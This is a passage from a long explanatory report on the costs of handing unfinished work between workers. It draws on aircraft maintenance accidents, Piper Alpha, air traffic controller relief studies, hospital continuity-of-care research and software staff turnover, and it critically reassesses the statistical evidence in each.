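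An independent inspection would have been a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Airlines must have an inspector check certain critical jobs, and the work cards marked the boot change as one of them. The airline's managers and inspectors maintained that it was not, so the night inspector took only a quick walk around the tail. The plane's manufacturer and the NTSB disagreed with the airline. But a proper inspection would have covered the right boot, which the night shift had changed, and the empty screw holes were on the left. The night inspector had already been on top of the tail and missed them. The evening inspector had joined in the work himself, so he could no longer check it independently.

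On Piper Alpha a lock would have been better than a record, because a lock works even when nobody checks the record. Macleod and Richardson note that the platform did not lock the valves that isolated equipment under maintenance. Once the operators had reconnected the air supply, they could open pump A's valves from a panel beside it. However, the lock would have had to be fitted for the relief valve job. The operators knew that the pump repair had not begun, so they might well have removed a lock fitted for that repair.

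Industrial guidance combines these safeguards. For shift changes, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends that the sender and receiver meet face to face, use both speech and writing, and take joint responsibility, and that the receiver then cross-check the information. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors in Critical Communications* describes good practice at onshore sites, where staff always visit the job when they issue a permit and again when the work is complete. There they can compare the record with the equipment itself, which they cannot do by talking in an office.

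### An experiment with half-finished repairs

Some experimental evidence supports the advice to use both speech and writing. For *Passing the Baton*, Parke, Hobbs and Kanki had 50 people replace corroded nuts and washers on sets of eight large bolts. Five people took turns on each set, working ten minutes each. Each new part needed approval between shifts, so nobody could remove a part and fit its replacement in the same shift. The researchers tested each handoff method on ten sets.

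| What the receiver had to go on | Average number of bolts with errors, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Written notes only | 6.2 |
| Only the arrangement of the parts | 4.8 |
| Notes and an audio recording | 4.0 |
| Notes and a video recording | 3.6 |
| Notes and a face-to-face conversation | 3.5 |

Notes alone did significantly worse than notes with any kind of speech, although people who could only write produced the longest notes. Printed sheets did far better in the hospital experiment, but receivers there only had to repeat the facts, while receivers here had to match a description to a bench full of parts and continue the work.

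People with only notes also seemed to do worse than people with no notes, but the difference was not statistically significant and may reflect how errors were counted. An error was a bolt that someone had worked on but not completed correctly, so people without notes could have scored better by working on fewer bolts.

Recordings did almost as well as live conversation, even though receivers asked an average of 3.7 questions when they met the sender. This is weak evidence against Cohen and colleagues' view that a handoff depends on sender and receiver building an understanding together. Ten sets per method are too few to detect a modest advantage, and a row of nuts is easier to understand than a sick patient. Like the nine-hospital study, the experiment had no group without handoffs, so it cannot measure how much is lost by splitting the work.

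### From two accidents to a general cost

Accident inquiries, like hospitals' investigations of serious incidents, cover only cases that ended badly. They leave out the nights when a mechanic forgot to fill in a card but a colleague noticed the missing screws. In both cases here, people had been ignoring the procedures for some time, so sloppy handoffs were probably common and most of them probably did not cause an accident. John Lauber, an NTSB member who dissented from part of its report, thought the failures in Houston reflected the "normal, accepted way of doing business" at the airline. On Piper Alpha, permits were often missing signatures, and operators often did not inspect the site before they suspended a job.

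The NTSB found the airline's manual adequate and concluded that following it could have prevented the crash of Flight 2574. The supervisor in Houston could simply have taken the cards out of the package, which supports the argument that the fault lay with people breaking good rules and not with the handoffs. That argument is weaker for Piper Alpha, where the Cullen inquiry found no written procedure for shift handoffs and the lead operator decided what to pass on, according to Human Factors 101. The permit procedure did require operators and maintenance staff to inspect the site and sign off permits together, but at the end of a shift the operators were busy with their own handoffs. People will predictably skip a rule that requires them to be in two places at once, so some of the resulting harm comes from dividing the work, even if a better company would have reduced it.

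Macleod and Richardson report that an accident that killed a rigger on Piper Alpha in September 1987 had already exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the shift handoffs. The authorities prosecuted the operating company, Occidental, which pleaded guilty but did not substantially improve the permit system.

Similar mistakes happen with no sign of a handoff. In December 1992, 15 months after the crash, the crew of another Continental Express Embraer 120 felt vibrations soon after takeoff and turned back. A mechanic had left 14 screws out of a part on the wing, and the inspector had failed to notice. The FAA's account attributes this to the mechanic and inspector and does not mention a shift change. In 1990 the windscreen of a British Airways jet blew out at 17,300 feet and the captain was partly sucked through the opening. The FAA's *FFP Operator Manual*, a guide to failures to follow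 procedures, reports that the shift maintenance manager had fitted the windscreen himself, with bolts that were too small. About a third of the Australian airline maintenance incidents in the ATSB's *Human Factors in Airline Maintenance* (1997) involved absent-minded slips and lapses, which can happen without a handoff.

Estimating how much error shift changes add to this background would require comparing the error rate for jobs that crossed a shift with the rate for similar jobs that one crew finished. The available surveys don't provide these rates. *Best Practices in Shift Turnovers* (Parke and Kanki, 2008) examined 1,182 reports of maintenance incidents in a NASA database. Communication at shift change played a part in 46 of them, or 3.9 percent, and other communication problems in 37. The 46 incidents more often involved critical equipment and had severe consequences.

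The reports do not show how much maintenance crosses a shift, so it is unclear whether 3.9 percent is high or low. Shift changes would be a major hazard if one job in a hundred crossed a shift, but 3.9 percent would look reassuring if half of all jobs did. Some of the other incidents may also have had an unnoticed connection to a shift change. The greater severity of the shift-change incidents may mean that handoff errors are more dangerous, or that airlines do more of their critical work in long jobs that cross shifts. Parke, Hobbs and Kanki cite this study for the claim that errors and accidents in hospitals, control centers and maintenance occur disproportionately after shift changes, but a comparison of incident reports cannot establish that for maintenance.

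Other industrial evidence has the same limitation. HSE states that most accidents caused by failed communication at shift change involved planned maintenance, but it gives no rate. HSE also studied handoffs at 16 offshore companies. According to the Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10*, some of these companies had had accidents involving miscommunication at shift change, and some did little or no monitoring of handoffs. In their 2013 review, Wilkinson and Lardner found little new original research since Lardner's 1992 study.

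Company records are unlikely to show how often a shift leaves unfinished work unrecorded. As the NTSB pointed out, once a mechanic has finished a job and signed the card, a later inspector cannot tell that the previous shift failed to note its unfinished work. Shortly after the crash, a special FAA inspection of the airline found very few safety deficiencies and none in its shift handoffs. To find these omissions, a researcher would have to be in the hangar at the shift change and compare the cards with the planes.

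### Where to divide the work

Companies can avoid some of this risk without making anyone work longer. HSE advises them to plan maintenance so that one shift can finish it, if possible. In Houston that would have meant leaving the boots to the night shift. The plane entered the hangar only an hour before the shift change, so starting early gained at most an hour of work from each of the three men, and it split between two shifts a job that one could have done alone. The harm from dividing long work therefore depends on where the divisions fall as well as how many there are, and the same may be true of AI sessions that inherit half-finished features.

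Some jobs take too long to finish in any single shift. Twelve-hour shifts reduce the number of handoffs and let crews finish more maintenance before they go home, according to Wilkinson and Lardner, but they may leave workers more tired. The same two people also often hand the job back and forth on these shifts. This helps them keep a shared understanding of the work, but if that understanding is wrong, it may be a long time before anyone else sees the job and corrects it.

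## Rebuilding the picture of a live situation: air traffic control

An air traffic controller's work changes while the sender is still describing it, unlike the tail of Flight 2574, which stayed as the evening shift had left it until somebody touched it. An airliner cruising at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, and away from airports controllers commonly have to keep aircraft five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If a sender read out the position of every aircraft in a busy sector, the first positions would be out of date before the sender reached the last.

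A radar screen shows the incoming controller where every aircraft is now, but not what the outgoing controller was going to do next. Suppose two airliners at the same altitude are 90 miles apart and will reach the same point in eight minutes. The outgoing controller plans to turn one of them in about four minutes so that it passes behind the other. On the screen, the incoming controller sees two aircraft far apart and no sign of the planned turn.

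Controllers use "the picture" to mean their understanding of where the aircraft are, where they will be, and what the controller intends to do about it. A checklist can remind the outgoing controller to mention a planned turn, but the incoming controller still has to connect the words to the right aircraft symbols on the screen, understand the reason for the turn and remember it at the right moment. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008), a study for the FAA, therefore argues that a spoken briefing is necessary but not sufficient.

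### How one controller relieves another

Controllers use the word "handoff" for passing a single aircraft to the next sector. They call a change of controller "position relief", and FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) divides it into four steps:

1. **Preview.** The receiver reads the displays of weather, closed runways and broken equipment, then watches the traffic and listens to the radio while the sender carries on working.
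2. **Spoken briefing.** The sender explains anything unusual, describes the traffic, and says which aircraft are in radio contact. The receiver asks questions.
3. **Assumption of responsibility.** The receiver states that he or she has taken over. The sender releases the position and notes the time.
4. **Review.** The sender goes back over the checklist and notes, corrects any omissions, and watches to see whether the receiver needs help.

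AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a controller's account, describes a handoff given while the sender was still handling traffic. She explained that a neighboring control center had given her sector extra freedom to turn arriving aircraft, but only for another forty minutes, and warned that the controller next door was a trainee who passed aircraft on late. Just then the trainee let a small plane approach her airspace without passing it on, and she dealt with it. A little later she broke off again to clear an airliner to approach the runway. She did not need to describe either event afterwards because the receiver, sitting beside her, had heard both.

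Unlike the mechanics in Houston, the two controllers overlap before and after the transfer. Overlapping beforehand lets the receiver form expectations and compare them with the briefing. Bailey and colleagues describe the mental work with a model adapted from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. The receiver recalls how the sector normally looks, updates that picture with the current traffic, works out the sender's plan, projects it forward to look for conflicts, and only then adopts or changes it. An experienced receiver may be tempted to skip working out the sender's plan and rely on a feel for the sector. A recording of the briefing would not show this, because the sender would have said everything required.

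According to Bailey and colleagues, the sender generally stays to watch for less than 30 seconds after the transfer. That may be long enough to notice that the receiver has missed a radio call, but not that they have forgotten a turn due in four minutes.

Regulators continue to adjust the procedure. FAA's *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011) explains a revision that followed several incidents in which controllers and aircraft lost communication. Since July 9, 2026, FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026) has required controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing. SKYbrary's *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions* (2026) describes incidents at a European air traffic provider in which senders had not passed on information or receivers had not absorbed it. These incidents show that the picture sometimes fails to transfer, but calculating how often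 would require counts of errors.

### Errors soon after taking over

The FAA counted an "operational error" when a controller let aircraft get closer together than the rules allowed, or too close to terrain or an obstacle. Most did not come close to a collision. *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, 2012) examined 1,293 errors from 2001 to 2003 and found 15 in the most serious category, in which the aircraft kept less than 34 percent of the required separation.

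For decades researchers have noticed that these errors cluster early in a controller's time on position. *The Role of Shiftwork and Fatigue in Air Traffic Control Operational Errors* (Della Rocco, 1999) analyzed 3,222 records from 1988 to 1994, excluding those from control towers. Controllers made 46 percent of the errors within 30 minutes of taking the position, and more in the first 15 minutes than in any later 15-minute period. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 154 documents going back to 1960 and found a relatively high percentage of errors in the first 20 minutes, at different kinds of facilities and during much of the day.

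It is unclear whether receivers make these errors because they have not yet built the picture. The FAA acted on a version of this idea and repeatedly tried to improve the briefing, but Schroeder and colleagues found that investigators attributed only a small percentage of errors to the briefing. They also found that nobody had systematically checked which of 222 attempts to reduce errors had worked.

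### Correcting for time at work

The clustering may have a duller explanation. Every stint has a first half hour, but many stints end before a third. Suppose 100 controllers each work at least 30 minutes, 60 of them go on to complete an hour, and 20 of those go on to complete 90 minutes. Together they work 100 first half hours, 60 second ones and 20 third ones, so the first half hour holds

100 ÷ (100 + 60 + 20) = 56 percent

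of all working time. If errors were equally likely at every moment, 56 percent would fall in the first half hour. Half the errors there would be no excess at all, and Della Rocco's 46 percent would be fewer than expected.

Neither the 1999 report nor the 2008 study corrected for this. Della Rocco wrote that an estimate of exposure was needed to compare error rates at different times of day. Bailey and colleagues suspected that exposure explained the early errors, but they could not get records of ordinary working time. Agreements between the FAA and its staff prevented the release of those records, even for research.

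Bailey later obtained such records for 2006 from six busy centers that handle traffic between airports. The records cover 1,397,206 stints and 290 errors. Bailey divided the errors in each ten-minute interval by the number of controllers still working. The table below regroups these counts into half hours. Its figures for hours worked are estimates, which assume that controllers who stopped during a ten-minute interval did so halfway through it on average.

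| Time since taking the position | Errors | Hours worked (estimate) | Errors per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | 145 | 606,000 | 24 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 85 | 388,000 | 22 |
| 60 to 90 minutes | 47 | 161,000 | 29 |
| 90 to 120 minutes | 11 | 45,000 | 24 |

Controllers made 50 percent of their errors in the first half hour of a stint, which accounted for 47 to 50 percent of their working time, depending on how long the longest stints lasted. Errors were therefore at most slightly more frequent in that half hour than later. In the first ten minutes, when a controller's picture of the traffic should be weakest, the rate was about 23 errors per 100,000 hours, close to the average for the whole stint.

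Bailey calculated that faulty handoffs might explain 14 of the 52 errors in the first ten minutes, because the error rate fell from 0.004 percent in that interval to 0.003 percent in the next. But most of that drop comes from rounding. The unrounded rates are 0.0037 and 0.0034 percent, which leaves four or five errors to explain. The rate also rose again in the third interval, and Bailey had no explanation for the rise.

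Another of Bailey's figures needs correcting before anyone uses it to estimate how a handoff affects the risk of error. The report puts the risk at four errors per 100,000 sign-ons, and AeroSafety World (2012) repeats this, but four per 100,000 is the risk in a ten-minute interval. There were 290 errors in about 1.4 million stints, so the risk per sign-on is about 21 per 100,000.

The error rate reached about 35 per 100,000 hours between 60 and 70 minutes into a stint, then fell to 17 between 80 and 90 minutes. It was even higher just before two hours, but that figure is based on only four errors. Bailey suggested that controllers may be most vulnerable late in a stint, perhaps because of fatigue, but growing tiredness is hard to reconcile with the drop after 70 minutes.

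### What an equal error rate could hide

Bailey's figures are good evidence against a large, lasting rise in errors after a change of controller, but much weaker evidence against a brief one. If incoming controllers were twice as likely as usual to make an error in their first two minutes and no more likely after that, the error rate for the first ten minutes would rise by only 20 percent. With 52 errors in that interval, chance could easily hide such a rise. The data are compatible with a rate in the first ten minutes anywhere from more than a quarter below the later rate to about 40 percent above it.

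Hours worked are also an imperfect measure of exposure, because controllers handle many more aircraft in some hours than in others. SKYbrary's *The Handover-Takeover Process (Operational ATC Positions)* advises controllers to change over when demand is low, and Bailey and colleagues found that ordinary replacements tended to happen when traffic was light. If receivers start with fewer aircraft and still make as many errors per hour, they may be making more errors per aircraft.

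When a controller is becoming overloaded, a supervisor may split the sector or bring in a colleague to take over some of the tasks. This hands off part of the work when the controller has the least time to explain it and the receiver most needs an explanation. Bailey and colleagues found that these transfers were often rushed because somebody had asked for help, or offered it, too late. Of the 74 accounts of errors that mentioned the relief briefing, 13 involved this kind of assistance.

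The comparison is also between receivers who have often just rested and controllers who have been working for an hour, so Bailey's rates are closer to the net effect of a handoff than to the harm from lost continuity alone. The figures are from 2006, and according to AeroSafety World the FAA has since changed how it reports and investigates errors, so any comparison with later counts would have to allow for that.

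### Did investigators blame the briefing?

Investigators' findings offer a more direct way to look for harm from handoffs, but they turn out to be unreliable. The share of errors linked to the relief briefing depends heavily on what counts as a link:

- In the 1999 report, investigators listed a deficient briefing as a cause of 5.1 percent of errors.
- In the 2008 study, they ticked the briefing as a cause in 455 of 1,965 errors, or 23 percent.
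- Bailey and colleagues could find details of what had gone wrong with the briefing in only 37 of those 455 cases, or 2 percent of all the errors.

The 455 ticked cases were spread over the stint in much the same way as errors in general, with 21 percent in the first ten minutes. If bad briefings had caused them all, we would expect more of them early in the stint. Experienced controllers suggested that some investigators reported any departure from procedure, such as an unused checklist, whether or not it had contributed to the error.

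The 37 cases with details look more like the results of failed handoffs. Slightly more than half fell within the first ten minutes. In nine of these early cases, investigators blamed the receiver for not using what they had been told, and in five they blamed the sender for an incomplete briefing. These numbers are small, and an investigator may be more likely to suspect the briefing when an error follows soon after it. Still, they fit the finding from the Chicago hospital that a sender can mention a fact without getting it across. The early cases are also compatible with Bailey's flat error rates, because they make up only about 1 percent of all the errors in the 2008 study.

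The true share could be higher than 2 percent. Investigators used the recording to check whether the briefing was complete and whether the receiver used it, but they did not assess whether the receiver had an accurate picture before taking over. If a receiver heard a complete briefing, misunderstood the sender's plan and then overlooked a conflict, the investigator might well record a failure to use the radar display properly. Bailey and colleagues tried to address this by looking for errors in which the controller had failed to notice, understand or project what was on the screen. But investigators had recorded such failures in 70 percent of all errors, at every stage of a stint, so this measure could not identify the errors that began with a handoff.

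### A new controller, or one returning from a break?

Even if controllers clearly made more errors early in a stint, that would not prove that losing the outgoing controller's picture was the cause, because a controller returning from a break also has to get back into the work. In the 1999 report, 47 percent of errors occurred in stints that followed a break, 12 percent in stints that followed the start of a shift, 10 percent in stints that followed a briefing before duty and 7 percent in stints that followed lunch. These percentages cover errors at any point in the stint, and they do not show that breaks are dangerous, since a large share of all stints may follow a break.

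To separate the two effects, researchers would need controllers who experience one without the other, such as those who move straight from one busy sector to another and have to learn new traffic without having stopped work, or those who return from a break to an empty sector and have no traffic to learn. The FAA's older database recorded the time since a controller took the position and the time since the controller's last break or other duty, so researchers could have used it to identify controllers who changed position without a pause. Della Rocco used both measures to look for links with the severity of errors, but did not compare controllers in these two situations. That comparison would also have required the hours worked in each.

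Controllers need a handoff even when they return to a familiar sector. After a half-hour break, a controller may find that most of the aircraft have left, whereas a nurse who comes back after twenty minutes finds the same patient. The controller can still use their knowledge of the airspace, but has to learn about the current traffic from whoever covered the break.

The answer would affect how often controllers should change over. Bailey and colleagues suggested avoiding unnecessary transfers when the sender has been working for ten minutes or less, and nearly one stint in ten in the 2006 records was that short. If inheriting traffic causes the errors, cutting these transfers would help. If the difficulty is getting back into the work, having receivers watch the traffic longer before they take over would help more.

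## Losing the doctor who knows the patient

Hospital patients stay for days, unlike the aircraft in a controller's sector, so the doctor who sees them every morning gets to know their cases. Familiarity is the knowledge of a case that a worker builds up over days and can only partly write down.

Imagine an 80-year-old man recovering from pneumonia. On his fifth day he is grey and out of breath after walking to the bathroom, but his doctor isn't worried, because on the second day he could hardly sit up. She has also noticed that his daughter, who says she can look after him at home, hesitates whenever anyone mentions the stairs. The next morning a new doctor takes over with an accurate note of the oxygen level, the antibiotics and the plan to send the man home. He sees that the man is grey and breathless and keeps him another night. The note contained everything I-PASS requires. The first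 doctor could have prevented the delay only by guessing which of her many impressions her colleague would need.

In *Trends in Inpatient Continuity of Care for a Cohort of Medicare Patients*, Fletcher, Sharma and colleagues (2011) point out that doctors often reach a plan through uncertain reasoning that the next doctor cannot easily recreate. Handoff notes do not transfer a family's trust in the previous doctor. In *Association of the Work Schedules of Hospitalists With Patient Outcomes of Hospitalization*, Goodwin, Li and Kuo (2020) write that families may be less comfortable following the advice of a doctor they have just met, especially about the end of life or where the patient should go after leaving hospital.

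### Hospitalists and their rotations

Hospitalists are doctors who treat only, or almost only, hospital patients. They provide most general medical care in American hospitals and usually work several days in a row, most often seven on and seven off. *The Effect of Hospitalist Discontinuity on Adverse Events* (O'Leary, Turner and colleagues, 2015) describes a large Chicago hospital where rotations ran from Monday to Sunday. On Sunday afternoon the departing hospitalist telephoned the next one, usually while both had the patient's record open, and on Monday the patients met their new doctor.

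Fletcher and colleagues followed 528,453 older Americans with pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The share who saw only one general doctor during their hospital stay fell from 70.7 percent in 1996 to 59.4 percent in 2006, even though the average stay became shorter. Hospitalists probably did not cause the decline, since patients treated only by hospitalists saw slightly fewer doctors than those treated only by other general doctors.

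In teaching hospitals, patients also change doctors because residents move to a new department every two to four weeks. The attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, may change on the same day or stay on.

### Long stays cause changes of doctor

In an early study of the effects of these changes, *The Impact of Fragmentation of Hospitalist Care on Length of Stay*, Epstein, Juarez and colleagues (2010) examined 10,977 patients with pneumonia or heart failure at 223 hospitals. They measured fragmentation as the share of visits by hospitalists other than the one who saw the patient most. A patient who saw one doctor on three days and a colleague on two had a fragmentation of 40 percent. After adjusting for age and severity of illness, they found that patients with pneumonia stayed 0.39 days longer, and patients with heart failure 0.30 days longer, for every additional ten percentage points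 of fragmentation. By that estimate, a pneumonia patient with 40 percent fragmentation would stay about a day and a half longer than a similar patient who saw only one doctor.

However, a patient who stays longer also has more chances to see a new doctor. This reverse causation can produce a large difference by itself. Suppose that changing doctor has no effect on anyone, and that a hospital changes its doctors every seventh night, admits the same number of patients every day, and has 70 patients who stay three days and 70 who stay six. A three-day stay includes two nights, so two sevenths of those patients will change doctor. A six-day stay includes five nights, so five sevenths will.

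| | Changed doctor | Kept the same doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who stayed three days | 20 | 50 |
| Patients who stayed six days | 50 | 20 |
| Average stay | 5.1 days | 3.9 days |

Patients who changed doctor stayed 1.3 days longer, although the change did nothing to them.

Epstein and colleagues used a percentage instead of counting doctors because they knew about this problem, but a percentage only reduces it. In the invented hospital, average fragmentation is 10 percent for the short stays and 21 percent for the long ones. A straight line fitted to the 140 patients rises by 0.30 days for every ten percentage points of fragmentation, the same as the real figure for heart failure. The match is a coincidence, and adjusting for severity would have removed some of the bias from the real study. Still, a result of this size could arise even if changing doctors did no harm. Epstein and colleagues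 called the direction of causality their largest potential limitation.

Two studies from the Chicago group had mixed results. *The Impact of Hospitalist Discontinuity on Hospital Cost, Readmissions, and Patient Satisfaction* (Turner, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) analyzed 18,375 stays. Costs were 0.9 to 12.6 percent higher, depending on the statistical model, when more doctors shared the care. Longer stays cost more, so reverse causation may have inflated these figures too. Readmissions were slightly less common with more changes of doctor, but the difference was significant in only one model. Patients' satisfaction with their doctors' communication did not differ significantly.

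O'Leary and colleagues looked for injuries caused by medical care in 474 hospital stays. Each additional doctor was associated with 1.75 times the odds of an injury. After they adjusted for length of stay and other differences between patients, the figure fell to between 1.14 and 1.38 and was no longer statistically significant. A second measure, the share of notes that the main doctor wrote, had no clear connection with injuries. These results are weak evidence that changing doctors is safe, because only 47 patients were injured. The highest adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from no difference to almost double the odds.

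The problem also arises in newer work. *When More May Be Better* (Berlin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relates the number of handoffs to length of stay in newborns with gastroschisis, a defect of the abdominal wall. A baby who stays longer will go through more handoffs, whether the handoffs help or harm.

### Comparisons based on doctors' schedules

A hospital normally sets its doctors' schedules before it knows how sick each patient will be. Researchers can therefore use the schedules to find patients who were likely to change doctors for reasons unrelated to their illness.

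*Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021) studied 597,288 admissions under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. It compared patients admitted one or two days before their hospitalist's last working day with patients admitted six or seven days before it. The second group had a good chance of going home before their doctor left. The table gives the share of patients in each group who died within 30 days of leaving hospital, adjusted for differences between the groups.

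| Patients | Arrived 1–2 days before the doctor's last day | Arrived 6–7 days before | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6% | 10.6% | −0.03 (−0.18 to 0.12) |
| Least sick quarter | 1.4% | 1.5% | −0.15 (−0.28 to −0.02) |
| Sickest quarter | 27.8% | 26.8% | +0.95 (0.51 to 1.40) |

Farid and colleagues needed the schedule because patients who saw two hospitalists were at higher risk of dying. Based on age and illnesses, their expected death rate was 11.6 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for patients who saw one. In a direct comparison, some of that difference would have looked like an effect of changing doctors.

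The design only partly separates patients who changed doctor from those who didn't. Patients who arrived late in a doctor's rotation were 64 percent more likely to see two hospitalists, but many of them saw only one, and some early arrivals saw two. If 40 percent of early arrivals changed doctor, then about 66 percent of late ones did. The two groups would differ by only 26 changes per 100 patients, so the effect of one change would be about four times the difference in the table. On that assumption, the overall result rules out a large average harm but not a small one, since it is compatible with a change of doctor raising the death rate by up to half a percentage point or lowering it by up to 0.7 points.

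The result for the sickest patients is harder to interpret. Farid and colleagues planned the comparison in advance but call it exploratory. Most of the excess deaths were among patients who arrived the day before the doctor's last day, 28.5 percent of whom died. Among patients who arrived two days before the last day, 27.2 percent died, close to the 27.1 percent among those who arrived six days before. If losing a familiar doctor were the cause, we would expect more deaths in both groups of late arrivals, since very sick patients often stay for several days.

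Goodwin, Li and Kuo compared doctors who worked in long blocks with doctors who worked scattered days. They studied 114,777 Medicare admissions of three to six days at 229 Texas hospitals, comparing patients within the same hospital. Doctors spent at least 67 percent of their working days in blocks of a week or more in the quarter of admissions with the most continuous schedules, and at most 30 percent in the quarter with the least. In the most continuous group, 6.5 percent of patients died within 30 days of discharge, compared with 7.2 percent in the least continuous group, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.88. Patients in the most continuous group also went straight home slightly more often, and their care in the month after discharge cost $223 less.

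Differences in patients' health are unlikely to explain this, because patients' characteristics had almost no connection with their doctors' schedules. But the difference in deaths looks too large for continuity alone to explain. Patients in the quarter with the most continuity saw only 0.3 to 0.5 fewer doctors during their stay. If that accounted for the whole difference, each extra doctor would have added about two percentage points to a death rate of around 7 percent, far too much to fit Farid and colleagues' overall result.

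Doctors who choose or accept scattered schedules may differ from their colleagues in other ways. MDedge describes a study of 392,797 hospitalizations in which 10.5 percent of patients died when their hospitalist was among those who worked the fewest days a year, and 9.6 percent when the hospitalist was among those who worked the most. Working fewer days might mean less practice, but Goodwin suggested in Physician's Weekly that schedules might explain the difference in deaths instead. In the Texas data, schedule continuity mattered about equally for doctors who worked many days and those who worked few, which is some evidence that continuity is not just a proxy for practice.

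A later study by the same group points the other way. Goodwin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Inpatient Continuity of Care with Complications and Length of Stay*, examined 617,680 Medicare admissions that lasted more than four days. They counted the hospitalists each patient saw in the first three days and tracked outcomes from the fourth day on. Every patient had the same three days to change doctors, so a longer stay could not produce more changes. Patients who saw two or three doctors stayed no longer than patients who saw one, and were no more likely to move to intensive care. New diagnoses of harmful drug effects were slightly more common, with odds ratios of 1.04 for two doctors and 1.07 for three. Because the study left out shorter stays, it would miss a one-day delay for a patient who was ready to go home on the third day, and would include that patient only if the delay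 was longer.

### When residents rotate

Denson, Jensen and colleagues' (2016) *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients* covered 230,701 patients at ten American veterans' hospitals, where deaths seemed to rise after residents' rotations ended. Patients counted as exposed to the change if they arrived before a rotation ended and left or died within a week after it. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *End-of-rotation resident handoffs associated with slightly higher patient mortality*, the adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital was 1.12 when the intern changed and 1.18 when both the intern and a more senior resident changed. Deaths did not differ significantly when only the senior resident changed.

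The exposed patients had typically stayed five or six days, compared with two for everyone else. Denson and colleagues adjusted for length of stay, but people who need a week in hospital differ from people who need two days in ways that records may not capture. They therefore compared only patients who arrived in the two days before a rotation ended with patients who arrived on the same days of the week two weeks later. The difference in deaths was no longer significant. This comparison is fairer, though it included fewer patients and so could have missed a small increase.

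*Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days* (Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues, 2023) covers 95,282 patients at four Toronto teaching hospitals. Patients counted as exposed to a changeover if residents changed on the first Monday after admission, so each patient had exactly one chance to count. Exposed patients stayed 0.20 days longer, or about five hours. Earlier estimates ran as high as 1.6 days, and Manzoor and colleagues attribute the difference partly to reverse causation in the older studies. They found no significant effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Some patients belonged to teams without rotating residents, so the true delay may be a little longer.

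From 2013 these hospitals moved the attending physicians' change to a Wednesday or Thursday, so that a doctor who knew the patients would be there when the new residents arrived. Before this reform, stays were 5 percent longer after a change of residents, compared with 2 percent longer under the new schedule. The improvement may be due to chance, and Manzoor and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably small.

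Residents in French intensive care units rotate every six months. *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes* reports no overall effect on deaths in the first month, but an increase among less severely ill patients. In the Medicare data, by contrast, the sickest patients did worse. Both patterns might be real, since new residents and new hospitalists present different risks, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely much on subgroup results.

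### What a new doctor does differently

Delayed discharge has the best support. In Toronto, 10.9 of every 100 patients went home on a day when residents changed, compared with 11.6 on an ordinary Monday. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that new residents hesitate to discharge someone they don't know, or are too busy learning about their other patients. But hesitation on the first day cannot explain most of the five hours, because if one patient in a hundred waits an extra day, the average stay rises by only about a quarter of an hour. The rest would have to come from slower decisions over the following days, or from a cause that has little to do with familiarity. For example, all residents in Toronto change departments on the same day, which may delay scans and specialists' advice throughout the hospital.

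A study from Ottawa, *The Influence of Hospitalist Continuity on the Likelihood of Patient Discharge* (2018), used call schedules to work out how long each hospitalist had been in charge of a team of patients. It covered 6,405 admissions, which the hospital assigned to teams more or less at random. An average patient had an 18.1 percent chance of going home on a given day under a doctor new to the team, and a 25.7 percent chance under one who had been in charge for four weeks. Deaths did not differ with the doctor's time in charge.

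Familiarity with the patient can explain only part of this. Few patients stay for four weeks, so most of the patients a doctor sees in the fourth week arrived long after the rotation began. The doctor may arrange discharges faster after getting to know the ward, its staff and the local nursing homes. Doctors near the end of a rotation might also try to discharge their remaining patients before they leave.

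New doctors may also change the plan. Turner and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the higher costs, while O'Leary and colleagues think a second look could catch a wrong diagnosis, which would offset some of the harm from lost information. Repeated tests are another plausible cost. Manzoor and colleagues mention additional investigations as a possible result of lost momentum, but did not count them. Denson speculated that the deaths in the veterans' hospitals happened because new doctors without a full picture of the patient made mistakes with medication or discharge. Medical Xpress' *Monthly resident handoff of patients may increase risk of dying* (2016) quotes him as adding, "We don't know the root cause of this."

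If familiarity takes days to build, changes of doctor in the first few hours, such as those in an emergency department, should do less harm. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* examined 21,136 emergency visits in Quebec City that ended in admission. Half involved a change of emergency doctor. In those cases, the later hospital stay was 1 percent longer and the risk of death was 11 percent higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The result is consistent with the idea but is weak evidence for it, because handoffs on ordinary wards have also shown little effect on deaths.

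A better test would keep the number of handoffs the same and vary how well the receiver knows the patient. Hospital schedules already create such cases. Epstein and colleagues note that a patient whose doctor takes the weekend off and returns on Monday may fare differently from one who gets a new doctor at every transfer. Both patients go through two handoffs, but the first patient's Monday doctor already knows them. *Development of a handoff continuity score*, a study of schedules in children's intensive care, shares the intuition that a doctor who already knows a patient needs less from the handoff, and says few researchers have studied it.

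## Staff turnover in software projects

Turnover, the departure of some developers from a project and the arrival of others, is a handoff in which the sender is usually gone for good. A hospitalist who has gone off duty can usually still answer the phone and may be back on the ward a week later, but once programmers resign, their colleagues often cannot ask them anything. Some developers do return, especially in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and offer improvements. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 18 such projects in which developers who had left had a 35 to 55 percent chance of returning.

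Often nobody takes over a departed programmer's work at first, either. Unlike a patient, who needs someone to take over on Monday morning, the files can stay as they are until someone needs to change them, perhaps years later.

### What the code keeps

Code is a better record of what a program does than any handoff note, because the receiver can read all of it and run it. Version control systems such as Git also record who last changed each line and when. The reasons for a design and the alternatives its author tried and rejected are much easier to lose.

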